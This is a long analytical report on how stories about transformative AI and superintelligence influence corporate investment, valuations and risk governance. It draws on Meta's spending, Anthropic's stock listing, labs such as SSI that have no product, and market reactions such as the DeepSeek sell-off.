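# How narratives about transformative AI shape corporate investment and risk governance

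## The stories told about AI, and who decides on money and risk

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) commit money years before anyone knows what the finished systems will do or who will pay for them. Managers and investors therefore rely partly on narratives, which are shared accounts of what a technology will do and why people must act now. Hype refers more narrowly to claims that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention, whereas a narrative can be sober.

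Most of the narratives in this report concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. AGI has no settled definition. Leach (2026) notes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it by economically valuable work, while Google defines it by the cognitive abilities of the human brain. At least one contract reportedly defines it by profits.

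At the end of 2025, Meta decided to invest heavily in AI before its new AI unit had a finished model to show. Its Llama 4 models had met a lukewarm reception that April, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called Alexandr Wang, a founder of Scale AI. Two days later Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position, beginning with a small team of exceptional people. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how this led to the new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang at its head. The unit had made progress by the end of the year, but "we haven't seen the models yet," Zuckerberg recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in the episode *Muse Wonder*, and Meta was about to spend $100 billion or $200 billion. He asked Wang whether he was sure. Wang answered that it was not clear at all, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without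 knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). Susan Li, the finance chief, repeatedly told Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

Meta went ahead, and now expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips) of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. When Zuckerberg explained on the podcast why Meta would want to build these models, he first said that superintelligence would let Meta run the company better and build all kinds of things, and then turned to the products.

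The two men told this story in the week Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from its new lab, which the company counts among the world's best. The gamble seemed to have succeeded by then, which makes it sound bolder. Zuckerberg gave his figure off the cuff, and Dina points out that investors cannot check it in any filing. Meta was also not guessing about everything, because other companies were already selling AI to millions of people and its own advertising business brought in a great deal of cash. It is therefore unclear how much of the decision came from the expectation of superintelligence, and how much any company with the same cash and the same view of the market would have done anyway. The same question applies to danger, since the people who approve the budgets also decide what level of possible harm to accept. AI works, and its revenue and abilities are growing fast, but it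 remains uncertain how much the story adds to those facts.

### The main narratives

Abundance is the most cheerful of these stories. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power (roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors), AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. With too little computing power, society would have to choose between them. "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build," he wrote, proposing a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He made the call to build without qualification, although the benefits he described were conditional and uncertain. Ten months later, the company's case had become more commercial. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) ties abundance to both the mission and "the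 economic engine that drives our business". It argues that cheaper intelligence makes more work worth doing, and that wider use brings in revenue and a clearer view of demand. Investors can at least check part of this case against sales.

Other people believe the transformation will come whatever anyone does. Masayoshi Son, whose Japanese investment group SoftBank has committed over $64 billion to OpenAI, told shareholders in June 2026 that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI". Tangermann (2026), in *Softbank CEO Who’s Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI Says It’s “Blasphemy”*, adds that Son did not rule out a crash, but said that electronics and cars crashed in 1929 and then rose for a hundred years. On this reasoning, even a collapse in prices would not count against his belief. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected in 2025 to the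 argument that if one company does not achieve AGI, another will. It believes this argument gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use.

The race narrative has a national and a corporate version. In a September blueprint for American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) contrasted 33 nuclear reactors under construction in China with none in the United States, and argued that nations succeed when they harness their resources. American lawmakers had already heard similar arguments. Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, mostly from the technology industry, and found participants describing other approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The corporate version appears in the prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes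 that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Those who spend heavily need not all believe in a single winner, though. One segment of the podcast with Zuckerberg and Wang is titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all".

Another story holds that AI could do enormous harm but somebody will build it regardless, so careful people should be among the first to do so. Anthropic made roughly this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, and called its position a calculated bet. It also told investors about the danger in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company lists "catastrophic or existential risks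 to humanity" among the things its technology could cause. At OpenAI, Altman has cited safety concerns as the reason not to go public in 2026, according to Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026).

Critics suspect that the warnings are themselves a form of promotion. AI Now argues that people who fear AGI and people who sell it both present AI as all-powerful, and that both therefore help the industry. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also think that disaster scenarios resemble hype, since both warn of a closing window for action and both draw attention, political power and venture capital. But they studied the assumptions in academic papers, and did not count anyone's investments. Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to doubt the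 suspicion. Mowshowitz read it closely and complained of the opposite fault: it mentions existential risk only briefly, and the company seems to want to sound as normal as possible. If fear sold shares, one would expect more of it there. (Lawyers have a large say in such documents, so this is only a hint.)

The sceptics also hold different views. In an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expect large effects, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when the technology is ready. On that view, it can be sensible to buy a data centre but foolish to set a three-year deadline for transforming the economy. The bubble account concerns prices. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, told Reuters in October 2026 that SoftBank was exploiting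 "hyper-excitement" to put very high valuations on businesses with relatively low revenues. He could be right even if AI proves as important as Son believes, just as railways changed the world but ruined many of their shareholders.

Doubts about AGI itself have held up less well. AI Now relied on a survey of nearly 500 researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was published in March 2025, so the respondents had not seen the models of late 2026.

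### How a story could move money

Robert Shiller, a Nobel prize-winning economist, treats stories as infections. In *Narrative Economics* (2019) he borrows a model from epidemiology. Divide a population into people who have not yet caught a story (S), people who are busy repeating it (I) and people who have lost interest (R). The number repeating it then changes at the rate

dI/dt = cSI − rI

where c measures how easily the story passes between people and r how fast they tire of it. It spreads while cS is larger than r, and fades once too few fresh listeners remain. Truth does not appear in the equation. A story may be catching because it is true, but a vivid false one can have the same c. Applied to AI, the model implies that enthusiasm for investing could rise and collapse with no change in the technology at all. Shiller's evidence is largely counts of words and phrases in newspapers and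 books, and he accepts that it is hard to tell whether a story moved the economy or the economy got people telling the story.

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that when the future is truly uncertain and investors have no odds to calculate with, they act as if some picture of it were going to come true, much as a reader goes along with a novel. He calls these pictures "fictional expectations", though they need not be false. They let a person decide without being able to calculate the odds, and they let many people who share the picture act together. Zuckerberg provided a near-textbook example when he asked whether Wang was sure, heard that he was not, and spent the money anyway.

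Sociologists who study new technologies add that promises bind the people who make them. In work going back to the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how an engineer wins a sponsor with a promise, the sponsor writes it into a plan, and the engineer then has to deliver it. Rivals who hear the promise feel obliged to pursue it too. Li's message to Wang that "this model has to work" belongs to the later part of that sequence. According to this literature, vague promises also last longer than exact ones because their backers can change the goal after a disappointment, which the backers of a drug with one purpose can't do.

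*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) builds on both Beckert and van Lente. Belsunces Gonçalves defines deep hype as a long-running pattern of overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set so far into an undefined future that nobody can check the promises now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, gathers around a product and fades when the product disappoints. Uncertainty sustains deep hype, and he lists nine kinds of it. Four are built into the idea of AGI (what it is, what it is for, when it will come, how it will make money), and five concern its consequences, from regulation to human survival. He argues that because AGI is always both close and far off, its promoters can demand money now and avoid being held to their promises.

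His own examples fit this only in part. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. People can hold both forecasters to these dates, although disagreement over what counts as AGI makes it easy to dispute a missed forecast. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is much harder to defend at the end of 2026 than when the paper appeared.

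The larger limitation is that Belsunces Gonçalves builds a theoretical argument on the statements of industry leaders and does not measure any effect on investment. He points to the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise in April 2025, a record for a private technology company, as a sign of how much money an undefined goal can attract. But OpenAI also had one of the most popular products in the world at the time, and that could explain the funding round equally well.

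### Who decides

A story can move large sums only if four groups of people believe it or at least go along with it. One group is the managers of the hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta), who can start with their companies' own money. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's revenue rose 26 per cent to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its capital spending nearly doubled. But that income has limits. Dina reports that the cash left after investment fell 91 per cent in the second quarter, to $784 million, and cites a Nikkei estimate of about $420 billion in debt that does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

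From the beginning, private labs have had to persuade outsiders to fund them. According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, Anthropic raised $141 billion before its share sale and still held $131 billion of it. Its operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A lab can therefore reach a point where customers matter as much as investors who believe its story about AI.

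SoftBank has gone furthest among the outsiders, backing OpenAI with $64.6 billion. It now borrows at up to 9.75 per cent, while Alphabet pays 5.2 per cent on a bond of similar length. Alex Clavel, a senior SoftBank executive, told Reuters that the rate was "still very reasonable" given how much OpenAI's value had risen. His argument rests on past price gains, which themselves depend on what other investors expect. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar said that the price already reflects an expectation that AI will take over a large share of the work now done by human brains. Lenders who doubt this can ask for more interest or stay away, and one fund manager told Reuters that he was staying away.

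Founders and boards also decide on money and risk. A board can in principle refuse a budget or delay a release, and some labs are public benefit corporations, whose directors have a legal duty to weigh a public purpose against profit. In practice, founders often hold the deciding votes. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra voting rights, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Where control is this concentrated, a story about AI may influence a company's decisions even if it convinces only a few people.

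### Three explanations

The first possibility is that the story causes the spending. If so, budgets should change when beliefs about AGI change, even if sales have not, and companies with similar customers but different beliefs should spend differently. The Meta decision supports this, but the evidence calls for caution because the account came afterwards from the winners.

Capability and demand may instead cause both the spending and the grand talk about AI. Executives who see models improve and customers pay would order more chips and also speak more grandly about the future. Spending would then follow orders and usage, and a company whose managers never mentioned superintelligence would build about as much. Belsunces Gonçalves himself grants that talk of AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of existing products.

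Alternatively, the need for money may cause the story. AI Now argues that presenting AGI as always about to arrive has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps investment flowing into computing infrastructure. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that forecasts of AGI's arrival often shift with funding cycles. Neither tests whether the need for money causes these claims. Researchers could do so by checking whether companies make bigger promises before they raise money, and whether their leaders tell investors something different from what they tell engineers or regulators.

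The three can reinforce one another: a story raises money, the money buys computing power, better models bring in customers, and the customers make the story easier to believe. They are easiest to tell apart in cases where one should be weak. A founder who controls his company's votes and can pay for much of what it builds with advertising revenue has less need to raise money with a story than a lab that must keep going back to investors. If he talks about superintelligence the same way the lab does, fundraising cannot be the whole reason for the talk.

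## How a belief about the future becomes a company's valuation

A founder who holds the votes and the cash can act on a belief without persuading anyone else. Outside investors have to put a price on it. In textbook finance, the value of a company depends on how much money its owners might receive in each possible future, how likely each future is, and how long they would have to wait:

V = Σₛ pₛ × Σₜ CFₛ,ₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

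Here pₛ is the probability of future s, CFₛ,ₜ is the cash that reaches the owners in year t of that future, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for taking the risk. With only two futures, an ordinary one and one in which the company's vision comes true after T years, the formula shrinks to

V = (1 − p) × A + p × B / (1 + r)ᵀ

where A is what the company is worth today in the ordinary case and B is what it will be worth on the day the vision comes true.

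A company might be worth $200 billion today in the ordinary case, and $10 trillion in ten years if it builds what its founders describe. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the $10 trillion is worth about $3.86 trillion today. Investors who give the vision a 5 per cent chance should pay about $383 billion for the whole company. If a persuasive talk raises their estimate to 10 per cent, they should pay about $566 billion, almost half as much again, even though the company's product, customers and accounts have not changed. Beliefs about timing matter nearly as much. If the same investors stay at 10 per cent but expect to wait fifteen years, the valuation falls to about $419 billion.

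Analysts also work backwards from a price to the belief behind it, but more than one belief can fit the same price. If this company sold for $1 trillion, its buyers might see a 22 per cent chance of a $10 trillion payoff, or an 11 per cent chance of a $20 trillion one. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so a future in which the company's AI kills a great many people counts as zero in the calculation, the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. Investors can therefore value a company very highly and also believe that its technology is very dangerous.

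### Why such beliefs are slow to correct

Suppose an optimist gives the vision a 10 per cent chance of coming true within ten years, a sceptic gives it 5 per cent, and both think any year as likely as another. If three years pass and it has not come true, the optimist should put the chance for the remaining seven years at 7.2 per cent and the sceptic at 3.6, so the optimist's figure is still about twice as high. The three years are weak evidence about who is right, because both thought the vision unlikely to come true in that time. A bystander who at first thought the two equally likely to be right would now favour the sceptic by only 50.4 to 49.6 per cent.

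Investors also see test results and sales figures, which would resolve the disagreement sooner if optimists and sceptics had agreed beforehand on what would count as progress towards AGI. They usually have not, because AGI has no settled definition. An optimist can therefore take a good quarter as confirmation, while a sceptic attributes it to ordinary software sales.

Venture capital funds have their own reason to pay for long shots. Most of the young companies in a fund return little or nothing, and a few enormous winners make up for the rest. A fund that puts $10 million into each of thirty companies and wants to triple its $300 million needs to get back $900 million. A single company that returns sixty times the stake provides two thirds of that. If the fund overrates a long shot, it loses at most $10 million, whereas missing the big winner can ruin the fund's results.

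The valuations from such funding rounds also tend to be too high. New investors often get better terms than earlier shareholders, such as the right to take their money out first, but the published valuation is calculated as if every share carried those terms. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined the legal terms of 135 American start-ups with reported valuations of at least $1 billion and found that these valuations were on average 48 per cent above fair value.

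Sceptics can normally bet against a company by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. They generally cannot do this with a private company. The economist Edward Miller explained in 1977 that if opinions differ and the doubters can only stay away, the optimists do the buying and set the price. In the example above, suppose half the investors believe the figure is 5 per cent and half believe it is 10. If the optimists have enough money to buy every share, the company sells for $566 billion, rather than the $474 billion halfway between the two estimates.

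A stock market listing helps people bet against a company's price only if enough shares are available to borrow. In March 2000 the network company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm, its handheld computer business, and planned to hand the rest to its own shareholders. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler report in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) that after one day of trading, Palm's price implied that everything else 3Com owned was worth about minus $22 billion. Many people noticed, but they struggled to borrow enough Palm shares to bet against the price.

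### A boom and a fall without a mistake

Shares in a new technology can also soar and then drop when everyone reasons correctly about it, as happens in models built by the University of Chicago economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi.

Their explanation of high prices starts from compound growth. If a company's growth rate over the next T years is uncertain, with mean m and standard deviation s, and follows a normal distribution, its expected growth over the whole period is

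E[e^(gT)] = e^(mT + s²T²/2)

A company certain to grow at 10 per cent a year for ten years ends up 2.7 times as large. If its growth rate is uncertain, with a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it ends up 4.5 times as large on average, because high growth rates add far more to its size than low ones take away. Investors should therefore pay more for a technology they know little about. If they later learn that it is exactly as good as their average guess, the price should fall. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi used a fuller version of this argument to show that technology shares at the height of the dot-com boom were not necessarily overpriced.

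*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds a second reason for the fall. At first, only a few small companies use the new technology. If it fails, the rest of the economy is barely affected, so investors can spread the risk and ask for little extra return. People watch these companies and revise their estimate of the technology's productivity. If that estimate passes a threshold, the whole economy adopts the technology. Good news therefore raises expected profits, but it also brings the economy closer to that point, where investors can't avoid the risk by holding other shares. They then demand a higher return, and the higher discount rate lowers the price.

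The two-futures example can reproduce this. If good news raises the chance of the vision coming true from 10 to 14 per cent, but the annual return investors demand on it rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the company's value falls from $566 billion to $518 billion despite its better prospects.

Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the prices of American railway shares from 1830 to 1861 and of internet-era shares from 1992 to 2005. They stress that such a boom and fall is easy to see afterwards but impossible to predict. The model can't account for Palm, where investors failed at simple arithmetic, and it assumes that everybody draws the right conclusions from the same evidence, which critics of the AI boom dispute. But in the model, shares can boom and crash even when investors reason correctly, so a crash in AI shares alone would not prove that investors had fallen for a story.

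### What the spending plans imply

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 infer beliefs about AI from companies' budgets instead of their share prices. They ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to make sense. Together the five companies spent $155 billion on long-lasting assets in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion over the four years from 2024 to 2027.

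Their calculation is short. They treat the 2022 spending as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies must have owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in step with productivity. So if productivity suddenly multiplies by x, the companies multiply their equipment by x in the first year, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Setting the total equal to the planned spending and solving for x gives

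x = (I/K₀ + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

where I is the four years' spending, K₀ the original stock and δ the share that wears out each year. If the AI sector (not the whole economy) has become about 2.7 times as productive, the spending just breaks even. If the gain is smaller, the companies are destroying value.

Wachter and Wachter then consider further breakthroughs of the same size. They give each of two years, 2029 and 2030, a 50 per cent chance of bringing one, which produces three scenarios:

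| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | GDP added by AI by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

They chose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, not because they estimated it. For the years after 2030, they infer a chance of 4 per cent a year from share prices. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid dividends of about 1 per cent of their share price. Shareholders who want a real return of 8 per cent must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year, and a 4 per cent yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives roughly that growth.

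Even the moderate scenario is well above the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, but it is modest compared with what some AI leaders predict. Wachter and Wachter interpret Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year. That would add $52 trillion to annual output and require about three further jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario. The spending up to 2027 requires no further jumps, so on these figures the companies could justify their budgets without believing the most ambitious predictions.

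But this conclusion depends heavily on Wachter and Wachter's assumption that the companies spent only in response to a gain that had already happened, and not in the hope of the next one. They admit that this is unrealistic, and that some anticipation would imply a smaller gain. In their model, raising the chance of a jump in the following year from zero to 50 per cent increases the stock of equipment worth owning from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, or by 78 per cent, with no change in productivity. If Zuckerberg and his peers were already spending in 2025 on what they hoped AI would become, Wachter and Wachter have wrongly attributed part of that spending to what AI could already do.

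The spending total is also partly a guess. No company had published a formal budget for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated a total of $1,090 billion from contracts and other disclosures. Amazon's part is based partly on computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy, and both labs rely on investors' expectations to raise money. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the formula would still give 2.4. The result is more sensitive to timing. In their slides on the paper, Wachter and Wachter get a gain between 3.4 and 5 if the companies do most of their catching up at the end of the period, as seems likely from the data.

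Most importantly, the method measures what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s for demand that did not come in time. They also cite older work on races in which the winner takes nearly everything, where each company invests as if it will win, so together they build too much. Their slides present two possibilities, a real productivity boom or "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They note that the boom appears in the investment data but not yet in the productivity data.

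### Labs with nothing to sell

The effect of a narrative on fundraising is easier to see in a company with no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion, most recently at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

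Under the payoffs used earlier ($10 trillion in ten years, discounted at 10 per cent) and with no payoff in the ordinary case, a $32 billion valuation implies a 0.8 per cent chance of success. The lab would have to sell many more shares before then, so today's owners might keep only half of the payoff, which raises the required chance to 1.7 per cent. Nobody in 2025 had evidence that could distinguish a 0.8 per cent chance from 0.4 or 3 per cent, although these chances give very different valuations.

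In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in Ilya Sutskever's lab, SSI, which still had no product to show. The lab said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (Chen, 2026) puts the investment at $5 billion and adds that Nvidia had received a rare look inside the lab. That amount is unconfirmed, and it is hard to reconcile with the total of $7 billion raised that *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reports. The Globes article, from late August, also suggested that the first product might be close.

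Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. It had no product then either, but that October it released its first, Tinker, a tool that lets customers adapt existing open models. Its investors could see something on sale within months, much sooner than investors in Safe Superintelligence, which had deliberately put off selling anything.

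Investors put billions into these labs with no customers in sight, but the vision alone may not have attracted the money. Both founders had helped build some of the most successful AI systems in the world, and large companies were offering individual researchers enormous pay packages at the time. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. A team like that has resale value even if the vision fails, so the ordinary case isn't worth zero. Nvidia also had a motive that a pension fund would lack, because a lab that buys ten times as much computing power may well buy Nvidia's chips.

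### Anthropic's listing

Investors could base their valuation of Anthropic on real sales. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that the November 2026 offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. The company sold roughly 956 million of them and existing shareholders sold the rest. The price was above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had first suggested, and it valued the company at $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, so the company was worth $2.01 trillion around noon and about $1.75 trillion by the evening. A first-day gain of 17 per cent is close to the long-run average for American listings. The $260 billion fall in value that afternoon is harder to connect to anything about the business. Much as with Palm, buyers were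 also trading only a small part of the company, about 5 per cent.

Revenue explains much of the rise in the months before. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in a funding round shortly before June. The valuation rose by 55 per cent between that round and the listing, not much more than quarterly revenue. Investors paid about 21 times annualised second-quarter revenue in the funding round and about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue at the listing, so they hardly needed a better story to justify the higher price.

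Investors needed a belief about the future to pay 22 times revenue for Anthropic. Suppose its sales stayed at their third-quarter pace, about $67 billion a year, forever, and the company kept 27 per cent of that as operating profit. (By Mowshowitz's figures, it kept 11 per cent in the third quarter, on an adjusted basis.) Discounted at 10 per cent, those profits would be worth about $180 billion before tax. Nearly nine tenths of the listing price therefore depends on growth that has not happened yet. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth even less, $144 billion, and calculated that a price of $2 trillion would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035.

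But growth does not necessarily mean AGI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes his own valuations of famous companies, had predicted that investors would price Anthropic on fashionable measures such as annualised sales rather than value it. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) then gave both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of the numbers. The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year on Claude had risen from fewer than 100 to 1,900, and computing costs had fallen from more than 250 per cent of revenue to 48 per cent. But growth had slowed in the third quarter as OpenAI gained ground and some customers moved to cheaper open models, and five customers still supplied a quarter of the revenue.

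He valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the price at which the shares later sold. *"幼儿园小朋友"要冲万亿营收？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that he assumed revenue would approach $1 trillion within ten years, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion, and that he called this assumption a narrative. To reach $1 trillion, sales would have to grow by about 31 per cent a year from their third-quarter pace. Even a sober valuation like this one relies partly on the story of transformative AI, though it does not include superintelligence. Revenue of $1 trillion is more than Amazon or Walmart took in during 2025, and it is hard to see where so much money would come from unless AI had taken over much of the work that companies now pay people to do.

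Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. In June, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that the company kept about 44 per cent of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, and that its fair value would fall by 70 to 81 per cent if that share dropped below 35 per cent. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), calculated what a buyer would earn at a price of $2 trillion. If revenue reached $193 billion in 2027 and then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, the return would be 11 to 14 per cent a year. If the third quarter's slowdown continued and revenue came to only $82 billion, the return would be 2 to 4.5 per cent, less than a US government bond paid. A buyer can't tell from six quarters of figures which to expect. Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*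 (2026) that the mathematics of such valuations can be perfect and still not matter much, since no one can forecast the inputs for a company whose main product didn't exist in its present form a few years ago.

### How a rising valuation became a loss

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a net loss of $80.7 billion, among the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of it arose because investors came to value the company more highly. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion through such notes, and the lender can exchange them for shares now worth $10 billion. If the share price triples, the company owes something worth $30 billion. Accountants record the extra $20 billion as a loss, even though no cash has left the company.

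Nolan reports that this charge came to $72.4 billion for Anthropic, while the business itself lost $693 million and brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. Damodaran describes the roughly $8 billion left after the charge as an operating loss, but Nolan's much smaller figure implies that most of it also came from outside the company's operations. The year before, such a charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Cape Fear Advisors similarly attributes the difference between OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion and its net loss of $60.4 billion to instruments of this kind.

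The charge reflects a real cost to earlier shareholders. The lenders receive shares at the old, lower price, so everyone else owns a smaller part of the company than if Anthropic had waited and sold the shares for more. The loss therefore doesn't measure whether customers pay enough for Claude. It grew because investors became more hopeful. If they had lost faith in AI during those six months, Anthropic would have reported a much better result.

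### When the story changes

If a share price depends partly on beliefs, it should move when people hear a new story, even if the facts are old. Researchers look for this by comparing the share's movement that day with the wider market's and checking what else happened that day.

The best-known case is DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time, and let anyone download it. A December 2024 paper on R1's base model had put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. Over the weekend after R1's release, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, and investors began to ask whether AI would need so many expensive chips. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for a single day.

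The timing suggests that the story moved the price, because the technical facts had been public for a week or more and the price moved when they became widely discussed. Apple and Meta, which would benefit from cheaper AI, rose that day, which suggests that investors were thinking and not just panicking. So the fall is good evidence that Nvidia's price depended on a belief about future demand for computing power, but it can't show that either the old belief or the new one was wrong. Nvidia regained about half the loss in percentage terms the next day, and by July it was worth $4 trillion.

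The second case is a piece of fiction, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which the financial newsletter Citrini Research published in February 2026 and wrote as if in June 2028. In it, AI works extremely well, companies replace their office staff, the dismissed workers stop spending, and the stock market collapses. The newsletter called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares in several companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply, and the S&P 500 lost about 1 per cent. Damodaran later analysed AI scenarios ranging from doomsday to no effect, largely in response to the Citrini piece and a report from Citadel.

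Citrini's made-up memo contained no news about sales or technology, so it would be close to an ideal test of whether a story alone can move share prices if investors hadn't had other news to react to. President Trump had announced new tariffs over the weekend, and on the same Monday IBM fell 13 per cent after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise the old programming language that many of IBM's customers depend on. The memo, the tariffs or Anthropic's announcement could have caused the drop in the market as a whole. The share prices of the companies that Citrini had singled out are better evidence, though a reader might have sold because the memo made a sound argument that he hadn't considered. The episode also shows that belief in powerful AI can lower valuations, at least for companies whose business AI might replace.

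The fall in Chinese AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is harder to use as evidence, because these shares respond to Beijing's policies, American export rules and sales of new shares as well as to opinions about AI. To attribute the fall to a story, one would have to show that these shares fell further than other Chinese technology shares on the days when the story spread, and that no company had reported bad results in the meantime.

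How far a company's valuation falls is a poor guide to how important the news is. When Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth became public, its implied value on prediction markets dropped by only about 4 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because traders already knew the company was going through a difficult period. Figures on actual sales moved Anthropic's price far less than a week-old model from a competitor's lab had moved Nvidia's.

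## Why large technology companies keep raising their AI spending

Investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they feared that its largest customers would need fewer chips. Those customers raised their budgets repeatedly over the next two years. The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars for the four largest hyperscalers and for Oracle, a database company that now also builds data centres on a huge scale. Wachter and Wachter compiled the figures up to 2025 and estimated those for 2027 in May 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the 2026 forecasts that the four hyperscalers gave investors in October. Oracle's 2026 figure is still the one from May.

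| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

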